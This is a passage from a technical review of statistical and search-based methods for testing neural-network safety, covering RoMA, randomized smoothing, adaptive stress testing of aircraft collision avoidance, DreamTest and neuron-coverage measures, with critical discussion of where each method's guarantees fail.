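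That figure depends heavily on $\delta$. Confidence scores add up to one, so a wrong class that scores above 0.5 must score higher than the right one. By the same curve, about 49% of the copies have a wrong class with a score above 0.5, so the network mislabels around half of the copies or more. RoMA counts only the 4% that the network mislabels with at least 60% confidence.

Counting failures is enough to estimate a failure probability of 4%, because 10,000 copies would contain about 400 of them. The curve matters when failures are rare. Around another image, the scores were normally distributed only after the transformation, and the threshold then lay 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to roughly one failure in 10,000. A run of 1,000 copies would usually contain no failures, so the estimate would depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

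Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR10 test images in 37 minutes. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Such differences matter if, for example, a sign-recognition network must be more reliable on stop signs than on parking signs.

### Beyond the last sample

Before the transformation, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the test images. With it, RoMA returned an answer for 90% of the test images, and for 82% of the runs in another experiment that varied the radius. It failed more often at small and large radii. Returning no answer is better than returning a false figure, but the images on which RoMA fails may differ from the rest, so an average that excludes them may be misleading.

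The Anderson–Darling test does not guarantee that the answers RoMA does give are sound, although Levy and Katz claim it does because it stops RoMA from treating abnormal data as normal. The test can detect a bad fit only where there are samples, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Beyond the samples, RoMA assumes that the scores still follow a normal curve. This cannot be exactly right for the raw scores, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and a normal distribution has no upper limit.

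Suppose that nearly all copies of an image have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other $10^{-5}$ of the copies lie in a small separate region where the network is confidently wrong. A run of 1,000 samples misses this region with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 0.99$$

The remaining scores are normally distributed, so they usually pass the normality test. The threshold of 0.6 is ten standard deviations above their mean, so RoMA estimates the failure probability at about $10^{-23}$, when it is actually $10^{-5}$. Applied to the same 1,000 passes, the 3/p rule would give an upper bound of 0.003, which is much weaker but correct.

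*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA as a basis for certifying AI products. It acknowledges that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region, so an unsafe system could be certified.

The test does catch other failures of the assumption. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters (tiny by current standards), used to label sentences as positive or negative. When words were swapped for others of similar meaning, the scores were normal for 82% of the 1,821 test sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When single letters were replaced to imitate typing errors, the scores failed the test even after the transformation.

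There are few enough single-letter changes to try them all, so the sampled estimates could be checked against the full results. One version kept the right label in 94.61% of all cases, compared with a sampled estimate of 94.44%. This agreement is weak evidence for the fitted curve, because failures were common and the sample was large, with 500 altered copies of each of 500 sentences, so counting the failures would also have given an accurate figure.

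### The comparison with exact counting

A stricter check needs a network small enough that its true failure probability can be calculated. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm called Exact Count that calculates this probability with a formal verifier. The verifier first checks whether a region of inputs contains any failure, then whether it contains any pass. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half, down to a fixed number of decimal places. It ends with pieces that each fail everywhere or pass everywhere, and the failing pieces' share of the total volume is the failure probability under uniform sampling.

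Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with their own version of this algorithm. On six synthetic networks, each with two or five inputs and 64 hidden nodes, the results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network. Exact Count took 3.5 to 13 minutes on the two-input networks, where it was sometimes faster than RoMA, and 44 to 62 minutes on the five-input networks.

This is a weak test of RoMA, because the six networks fail on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would also usually give estimates within one percentage point of these rates. The comparison barely tests the accuracy of the extrapolated tail, where an error of one point would be ten times the failure rate of a network that fails on 0.1% of inputs.

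They also tested RoMA on five of the 300-node collision-avoidance networks, using the property about distant, much slower intruders and sampling from the whole set of inputs it covers. Exact Count ran for 24 hours on each network without finishing, so there is no exact figure to compare with RoMA's. Levy and Perl later mistakenly described the one-point agreement as if it held for these networks.

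Marzari and colleagues tested the same five networks with a second algorithm, CountingProVe, and their figures allow a looser check. The algorithm repeatedly splits the region in two and keeps one part at random until the remainder is small enough for Exact Count, then scales the result back up. It repeats this process 350 times to produce limits that each hold with at least 99% confidence.

| Network | RoMA's failure probability | RoMA's time | CountingProVe's limits | CountingProVe's time |
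|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.82% | 13 min | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| 2.3 | 1.76% | 11 min | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 min |
| 2.4 | 1.04% | 15 min | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 min |
| 2.5 | 1.91% | 11 min | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 min |
| 2.7 | 2.79% | 10 min | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

All five of RoMA's estimates fall within the limits, each in the lowest fifth of its range. This is mildly reassuring, but the ranges are wide, and counting failures in a few thousand samples would be enough to measure failure rates of 1% to 3%.

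### Averaging over many inputs

A failure probability measured around one image reveals little about others, so Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended RoMA to whole categories with a tool called *gRoMA*. The tool draws images from a category, runs RoMA around each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. With 100 images from each CIFAR10 category, average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, although the aeroplane images all showed a single type of airliner. These scores are much higher than the network's reliability, since it mislabels 6.3% of unaltered test images and gRoMA leaves such images out.

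To bound the error from using only 100 images, they used Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent scores are certain to lie between $a$ and $b$, then the chance that their average is off by $t$ or more is

$$P\left(|\text{average} - \text{true mean}| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

They set $t$ at 5 percentage points. A robustness score is a probability, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the right-hand side comes to 1.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. They reported chances below 0.16% because they set $a$ and $b$ at five standard deviations on either side of the average, calculated from the scores. This is invalid because the limits have to hold for every image in the category, including badly handled ones that the sample missed. Even if the reported chances were correct, a tolerance of 5 points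 would put the upper limit for a measured failure rate of 0.48% at about 5.5%.

With the correct range of 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million images, even for an upper limit alone. A tolerance of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence would take $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. Testers can bound the average with fewer tests by drawing a fresh image each time, changing it once at random and checking the answer. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 passes in a row then support an average failure probability of at most 0.1%.

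### Adding the operational profile, cell by cell

A plain average also ignores how often each kind of input turns up in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine local failure probabilities with the operational profile. Zhao was part of this team, which saw the method as a possible source for the prior beliefs that conservative Bayesian inference needs. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

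$$\lambda = \sum_{i} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the chance that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell, and $\lambda$ is the overall chance of misclassification.

In their worked example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network assigns to a class. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divide the input space into 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004, which they assume are small enough for each to contain only one true class. They estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density, and $\lambda_i$ by sampling uniformly inside the cell and counting errors. If a cell contains collected points, they use those points to determine its true label. If it is empty, they run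 the network on random samples from the cell and treat the majority output as the true label.

The average failure probability over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raises it to 0.49%, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

However, the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the model's estimate. On a second synthetic dataset, the test error was 8.0% and the model's estimate was 0.83%. Dong and colleagues take the lower estimates as a sign that the networks are robust, but the majority vote may also explain them. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote treats its wrong answer as correct, and the cell appears to have no failures. Dong and colleagues concede that their assumption is strong where such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

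Another problem is that the confidence limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, assumes that estimation errors in different cells are independent. But the smoothing has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in the density at one cell will recur in its neighbours, and the real uncertainty must be larger.

Images make every step harder. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each into only five intervals would produce $5^{3072}$ cells, or about $10^{2147}$. Nearly all of them would contain static that no camera would record. Dong and colleagues instead train another network to compress each image into 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and convert points there back into images. They then sample some of these images, estimate the failure probability around each one by multilevel splitting (a method for rare failures), and take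 a weighted average of these estimates.

The result covers only inputs close to images like those already collected, not the regions between them. It also requires data in the same proportions as in real use, whereas developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of training images per class. Dong and colleagues list both determining this usage profile and labelling new inputs among the open problems.

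They also found that improving local robustness can reduce accuracy. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately perturbed images, raised the CIFAR10 test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. On a small ground robot, it lowered a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall.

### Random changes and chosen changes

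A low failure rate under random changes gives no protection against someone who chooses the change. Consider a very simple classifier that adds up the 3,072 numbers in an image and switches its answer if the total falls by $192\epsilon$ or more. Each number may change by up to $\epsilon$. If the changes are random, independent and uniform, most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is

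$$\epsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\epsilon$$

so a fall of $192\epsilon$ is six standard deviations and happens about once in a billion tries. An attacker can simply lower every number by $\epsilon/16$. The total then falls by $192\epsilon$, and the attack works every time while using only a sixteenth of the permitted change.

Real networks have curved decision boundaries, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to move each input value, and one who lacks them can often find out by trial and error. The failure rate under random sampling depends on how much of the space around an input produces failures, whereas an attacker needs to find only one failing point, however small the failing region is.

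Levy and Katz exclude attackers from their claims, but this example raises a concern about accidents too. Slightly dimming a photograph lowers all its numbers together, as the attacker did. Scratches, fog and low sun also change many neighbouring pixels at once, whereas uniform noise changes each pixel independently. A failure rate measured with uniform noise may therefore be far too low even for the accidents RoMA is meant to cover. To correct this, testers would have to sample from a realistic distribution of scratches and fog, which is harder to define than uniform noise.

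### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can produce a guarantee against attackers if engineers change the classifier using a method called randomized smoothing. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), and it turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to assign when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in $x$. In practice, engineers run $f$ on many noisy copies of $x$ and take a vote.

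Suppose that $f$ gives the top class with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ returns that same class for every input within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.

The proof rests on the fact that an attacker who moves $x$ by a distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The cloud before the move and the cloud after it overlap heavily if $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The attacker does best if the inputs to which $f$ gives the top class all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the top class's probability after the move is

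$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. The top class therefore keeps its majority. A tiny failing region, like the one that RoMA missed, does no harm to $g$, because it holds too few of the noisy copies to swing the vote.

For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and $f$ gives the same class to all 1,000 noisy copies. (Testers pick the class to check beforehand, from a separate sample.) The 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p$ solves $p^{1000} = 0.001$, which gives $p = 0.9931$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9931)$ is about 2.46, the radius is about 0.62. The risk that sampling produced too high a bound is at most 0.1%, and the radius follows from the bound by deduction. The tester generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, which is much harder to arrange in road testing.

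Extra samples increase the radius slowly. It is 0.80 if $f$ gives all of 10,000 copies the same label, and 1.09 if it does so for a million. For a CIFAR10 image with values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.62 covers a change of about 0.011 to every number, or roughly 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 14, so $f$ has to classify visibly grainy images. Engineers can raise $\sigma$ to get a larger radius, but $f$ then makes more mistakes and $p$ falls.

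The guarantee covers $g$, but $f$ on its own may still fail right next to $x$. A product that relies on the guarantee must therefore run the network many times for each image, which may be too slow for a car. Each certificate also applies to only one input and ensures only that the answer stays the same near that input, so if $g$ misclassifies a pedestrian, it will misclassify the nearby inputs in the same way.

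## Searching for failures in simulation, and judging the coverage of tests

Some failures only appear over time. A collision-avoidance network may give advice that looks sensible at every instant and still let two aircraft collide, because each turn changes the next situation. Engineers therefore simulate whole encounters. Most random encounters end safely, so engineers use algorithms that steer the simulation towards failure.

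### The parts of a simulated test

A simulation contains the system under test and its environment, which is everything else, such as other aircraft, sensors and wind. At each time step, the system observes the environment and acts, the tester picks a disturbance (a gust, sensor noise, a turn by another pilot), and the simulator calculates the next state. If nothing else is random, the sequence of disturbances $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ determines the whole run, written $f(x)$. Let $\psi$ be the specification, and let $p(x)$ be a model of how probable each sequence is in real use.

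In these terms, falsification looks for any $x$ whose run violates $\psi$, and most-likely-failure search looks for

$$\arg\max_x\, p(x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x) \text{ violating } \psi$$

The likelihood matters because a falsifier with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane too late for any driver to avoid it. We learn little about the system under test from such a crash.

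### Turning a rule into a number

A search needs to know which of two safe runs came closer to failure. For collisions, the smallest distance between the aircraft is often good enough. For more complicated rules, testers write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Let $d_h$ and $d_v$ be the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet. The rule against near mid-air collisions is then

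$$\square\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100)$$

which reads "always, not both closer than 500 feet horizontally and closer than 100 feet vertically".

Temporal-logic robustness converts this formula into a number. (It measures a run's margin of safety, and is a different thing from a network's robustness to small input changes.) Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. A comparison such as $d_h < 500$ becomes the margin by which it holds, $500 - d_h$. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "not" flips the sign, "always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. Applied to the rule above, they give

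$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

A positive $\rho$ means that the run obeyed the rule, and a negative one means that it broke it. Here is a made-up encounter, with only five moments for brevity:

| Time (s) | $d_h$ (ft) | $d_v$ (ft) | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 5,500 | 200 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 220 | 3,000 | 120 | 3,000 |
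| 20 | 1,400 | 140 | 900 | 40 | 900 |
| 30 | 620 | 90 | 120 | −10 | 120 |
| 40 | 1,900 | 60 | 1,400 | −40 | 1,400 |

The smallest number in the last column is 120, so $\rho = 120$. The aircraft were too close vertically at 30 seconds, but the run still met the requirement because the horizontal margin was 120 feet. If the intruder had turned a little harder and come within 450 feet at that moment, the larger of the two margins would have been −10, and the search would have found a failure.

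The scale of each variable can change which moment the search treats as the closer call. Suppose that at another moment the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 190 feet vertically. The margin is 90 feet, so the search would treat this as a closer call than the 30-second moment above. If testers divide each margin by its limit instead, the 30-second moment scores 0.24 and the other scores 0.9, which reverses the order. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists this scaling problem among the known difficulties, along with the sharp corners that minimum and maximum operations put in the score. Testers can rescale the variables only if they know the variables' ranges.

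Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show how small the margin can be. In a standard model of a car with automatic transmission, the specification requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tester sets seven throttle values and three brake values, spaced over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three values and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds, so $\rho$ is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which is a failure.

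### Ways to search

The simplest approach is to treat the whole disturbance sequence as one list of numbers and minimise $\rho$ with a general-purpose optimiser. Simulated annealing, for instance, changes the current sequence at random and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which lets it escape local minima. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of sequences, combine the best ones and mutate them. These methods need only a score for each run, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ sequences.

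Path-planning methods build sequences one step at a time and reuse the parts they have already simulated. The best known is the rapidly exploring random tree. It picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has reached so far, and applies a disturbance that moves the simulation towards the target. Stanford AI Lab describes how it found failures of an adaptive cruise control system that involved complicated movements by the car in front, which random sampling would rarely produce. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a sensible measure of distance between states, which is not obvious for two aircraft encounters that differ in speed, altitude and last advisory.

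Reinforcement learning trains an adversary to choose disturbances by rewarding it for bringing the system closer to failure. The adversary learns by trial and error which disturbances are effective in which states. This method works well for long runs and for randomness that the tester does not control, but it can need many simulations, and training is sometimes unstable.

Formal methods can also narrow the search for failures. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) tested control programs for a water tank and a car engine, using neural networks to model the physics. Their tool calculates bounds on $\rho$ for groups of runs, discards the groups it can prove safe, and leaves the rest to a falsifier. They report that this made finding failures up to 98% faster. The proofs assume a stated limit on how far the network model departs from the real physics.

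### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X before its approval. They tested the airliner version, which gives vertical advice and looks up its scores in a table, so their results concern the search method and not neural networks.

The method describes the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice with three ingredients:

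- The state is the state of the simulator, including the positions and speeds of the aircraft and whatever the collision-avoidance system remembers.
- The action is the next disturbance $x$.
- The reward for each step is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more, and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability density, so a run scores higher if its disturbances are more likely. The other two terms have to be large enough for failure to take priority over likelihood. One near-collision in the experiments had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, whose natural logarithm is about −40. A run that never breaks the separation rule has a closest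 distance of at least 100 feet, so it loses at least 100 points if $d$ is in feet, and the improbable failure normally still scores higher.

The aviation authority supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden memory, so the search could not see the full state. Lee and colleagues got round this by letting it choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes which random values come next, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter exactly. The list of seeds so far can therefore stand in for the state. A tree search then repeats four steps:

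1. Start the encounter from the beginning and move down the tree of seeds already tried. At each point, pick the seed with the highest value of
$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$
where $Q$ is its average total reward so far, $N$ counts the visits to this point and $n$ the times this seed was chosen there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add new seeds slowly, so that there are never many more than $0.5N^{0.85}$ at any point. After 2,000 visits to the starting point, that allows about 320.
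3. On reaching a new point, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update $Q$ along the path, and store the run if it is the best so far.

A search over seeds can keep a promising turn but cannot try a slightly sharper one, because seed 41 and seed 42 may produce completely different turns. A search over physical disturbances would not have this drawback.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from an encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations of each. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. The search controlled how the pilots flew otherwise. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In a second experiment, three aircraft flew towards a common point, and the search found near mid-air collisions in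 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 simulations of each. These percentages are not accident rates, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble.

Many of the failures depended on very unusual behavior by pilots. Some pilots began by steering against their advisory, and others suddenly climbed or dived toward an aircraft they were about to pass safely. The three-aircraft tests also revealed a design problem. ACAS X aircraft agree in pairs on who climbs and who descends, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages. The system then told them all to hold the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds failures that matter.

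A variant runs two systems and rewards the search when one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 encounters in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, and 39 of the reverse. Many of these were near-duplicates because the search kept up to ten runs from each starting position. It is better to compare the number of distinct starting positions that led to such failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Ordinary random simulation also found ACAS X safer, so the search at least ranks these two systems correctly.

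Testers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes it in an approach to assessing ships.

### Recent results on trained networks

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carefully compares testing methods on three neural network controllers that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. One parks a car, one keeps a simulated humanoid on its feet, and one, known as DonkeyCar, steers a car from camera images. A test is a starting configuration, such as a parking layout or the shape of a road. Each method had ten trials and could run only 50 configurations in the simulator per trial.

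DreamTest saves simulator runs by learning an approximate copy of the controller and its surroundings from the controller's training log. It runs each candidate configuration in this copy many times and averages the predicted chance of failure. In the simplest version of the search, it ranks 3,000 candidates this way and sends the top 50 to the real simulator. A failure counts only if it occurs in the real simulator and the log doesn't already record that configuration as failing.

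| Controller | Failure rate on logged configurations | Failures expected in 50 tests at that rate | New failures, random testing | New failures, best DreamTest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | at most 4 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 6.4 | under 1 | 12.2 |

For parking and the humanoid, guided search clearly finds many more failures than would be expected by chance. In the DonkeyCar row, random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 roads, although the controller's 12.8% failure rate on the logged roads would imply about six. The random roads were presumably easier than the logged ones, in which case DreamTest's advantage of more than ten to one partly reflects the choice of roads. Measured against the failure rate in the log, the advantage is about two to one.

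No single search algorithm was best. Hill climbing, which starts from a known failure and improves it step by step, found the most failures in parking (14.5, against 6.6 for ranking), but ranking was far better on DonkeyCar. An evolutionary search there averaged 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. When Xu and colleagues grouped failures by how the car left the road, the 3.8 new ones covered 1.1 groups on average, compared with 4.8 for ranking. A raw count of failures can therefore greatly overstate how many different problems a search has found.

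Language models can also run the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave one the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs, and asked it for the next input to try. On 14 of 21 specifications, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it usually succeeded on the first try. The names may partly explain this, since a model can use the word "throttle" to guess that full throttle will break a speed limit. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have been trained on them.

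### What an empty search shows

Of the 100 two-aircraft encounters that Lee and colleagues searched, 82 produced no near-collision. They say plainly that they cannot tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the search failed to find one. The value of an empty search depends on its power, $w$, the probability that it would have found a failure if there was one. If an assessor initially gives probability $\pi$ to the existence of a failure, then after an empty search the probability is

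$$\frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w) + (1-\pi)}$$

Starting from 50%, a search with 90% power reduces it to 9%, and a search with 10% power only to 47%.

A search that finds no failures is evidence about whether a failure exists, not how often one would happen. To bound the failure probability, testers need to know the search's power, meaning its chance of finding a failure, on every system with an unacceptable failure probability. If a search finds a failure at least 95% of the time in any system with a failure probability above $p$, an empty result supports $p$ as a 95% upper bound. Random testing from the operational profile has this property for any system, which is why the 3/p rule works. A guided search may be much more powerful in practice, but nobody has a formula for its power on an unseen system. Stanford AI Lab lists this as an open problem.

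Testers can at least measure a search's power on systems with known failures, for example by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. In a neural network, they can corrupt some training labels, remove part of the training data or alter some of the weights, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues did in *DeepMutation* (2018). If a search finds all of 20 planted faults, its power against such faults is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and real faults may be harder to find. A network with randomly damaged weights may fail in many parts of the input space, while a failure that kills someone may occur in only one small part.

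Shared benchmarks are another way to judge how well a tool finds failures. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for falsification tools, uses models with known violations and counts how many of ten attempts succeed. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares the tools from the 2024 round. One of them, FReaK, needed very few simulations on most problems but could not find the violations in a model of an F-16 fighter or in one of the engine-control problems, where another tool succeeded. A tool that solves every easy problem can therefore still be unable to find a particular failure. Repeated attempts also matter because these searches start at random. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes 100 attempts with simulated annealing for each combination of system and formula. If such a search finds an existing violation 70% of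 the time, about three in ten attempts will miss it by chance.

Xu and colleagues' results include some clear cases in which a search misleadingly found no new failures. The parking controller fails on 1.4% of the logged configurations, but one combination of predictor and evolutionary search found no new failure in any of its ten runs. A tester who used only that combination would have run 500 simulations without finding one.

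### Coverage of situations

If testers cannot measure a search's ability to find failures, they can still measure how thoroughly its tests cover the space of disturbances. The *Survey* describes two geometric measures of coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test, so a small value means that there are no big gaps. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, across regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the total volume.

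Both become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. The car transmission has only ten input values, but dividing each range into ten intervals gives ten billion cells. At one simulation per second, visiting each cell once would take 317 years. Testers can instead measure coverage of the states that the simulation reaches, which is often more manageable. But many states may be unreachable, in which case coverage stays low however long they test. They can stop when further tests barely increase coverage, though this also happens when a search is stuck.

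For cars, testers usually describe the operational domain as a list of conditions, such as weather, light, type of road and density of traffic. With ten conditions and four settings for each, there are about a million combinations but only 720 pairs of settings, and about 30 well-chosen tests can include every pair. This works well if failures come from one or two conditions. The tests can easily miss a failure that needs night, rain and a pedestrian in dark clothes, because 30 tests can include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of settings for any three conditions. Pair coverage also gives a common situation and a very rare one the same weight, so full coverage does not imply a low failure rate. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of adequate coverage measures as a limit of testing and simulation.

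### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured the share of a program's code that their tests run. This is useless for a neural network, since a single image runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a test set $T$ and a network with a set of nodes $K$, neuron coverage is

$$\frac{\left|\{k \in K : a_k(x) > \tau \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{|K|}$$

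where $a_k(x)$ is the output of node $k$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until they disagree, while also trying to activate nodes that earlier tests left inactive. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving network would have steered into a guard rail. Disagreement spares people from labelling the images, but it reveals nothing when all the networks make the same mistake.

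High neuron coverage is easy to reach. Suppose that each node in one of the 300-node collision-avoidance networks, with a threshold of zero, is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others. Ten random inputs would then leave an average of only 0.3 nodes never activated, and would reach 100% coverage about three times in four. But those ten inputs produce at most ten of the $2^{300}$ possible patterns of active and inactive nodes, and errors usually depend on which nodes are active together.

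Researchers responded with finer measures. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) divides the range of values that each node takes on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. It also counts values outside that range. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) measures how unusual the node outputs for each input are, compared with those for the training data. One version finds the training example of the predicted class whose node outputs are nearest to the input's. It divides the distance between the two by the distance from that training example to the nearest example of any other class. A ratio near or above 1 suggests that the input lies close to a boundary between classes. Surprise coverage is the share of the range of these ratios that the tests fill.

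The main question about coverage is whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between the coverage of natural test sets and the number of misclassified inputs in them. They suspected that earlier successes came from the adversarial search that accompanied the coverage measure. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the link more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing attack algorithms to reward the activation of more varied nodes, then compared the resulting test sets. Those with higher coverage tended to find fewer errors, contain images that looked less natural, and produce predictions more concentrated on a few classes.

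Later results were mixed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended another sceptical experiment, with a larger network and sharper images, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods find fewer errors than methods that follow the network's gradients. But they also found that retraining on the errors from gradient-based methods did not fix the errors from coverage-guided ones, so the two kinds of search seem to find different problems. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) replied that earlier coverage measures used the wrong unit. They measured how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and reported that this measure tracks the diversity of a test set much better. Their result is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of variety, but variety alone does not show how many errors remain.

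Coverage can also guide a search over time. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which tests neural-network controllers by minimising temporal-logic robustness, but also keeps any input that increases coverage as a starting point for further search. The recent comparison by Xu and colleagues is less encouraging, though it used a different tool, which measures coverage of the states a controller passes through rather than of its nodes. On the parking task, that tool found 0.5 new failures per run with coverage guidance and 0.7 without. These numbers are too small to show that guidance hurts, but they are no evidence that it helps.

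On this evidence, a coverage percentage is useful for noticing what a test set has left out, but it is a poor reason to believe that a network is safe.

### Testing without a known right answer

Many tests need someone to decide what the correct output is. A simulator can detect a collision by itself, but it can't determine what angle a steering network should choose on a wet road. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids the need for a known correct output by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1.2 and for $\pi - 1.2$.

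The collision-avoidance network offers a natural relation of this kind. If we reflect an encounter left to right, a left turn should become a right turn. Testers can generate millions of encounters, reflect each one, and compare the network's outputs without consulting the table. They should compare the scores for each turn rather than the final advice, so that the score for a left turn in the original roughly equals the score for a right turn in the reflection. Comparing the advice fails for a perfectly head-on encounter with no earlier turn advisory, because that encounter is its own mirror image. Recommending either turn would break the rule, even though the network needs to recommend one. When testers compare scores instead, the two turns should tie, and the network can pick either.

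Tian, Pei and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *DeepTest* (2018). They added synthetic rain, fog, blur and other changes to road images, and checked whether the steering angle stayed close to the original. They found thousands of errors in networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition. A good driver might steer slightly differently in fog, so the tester has to choose a tolerance large enough to allow harmless differences but small enough to catch real errors.

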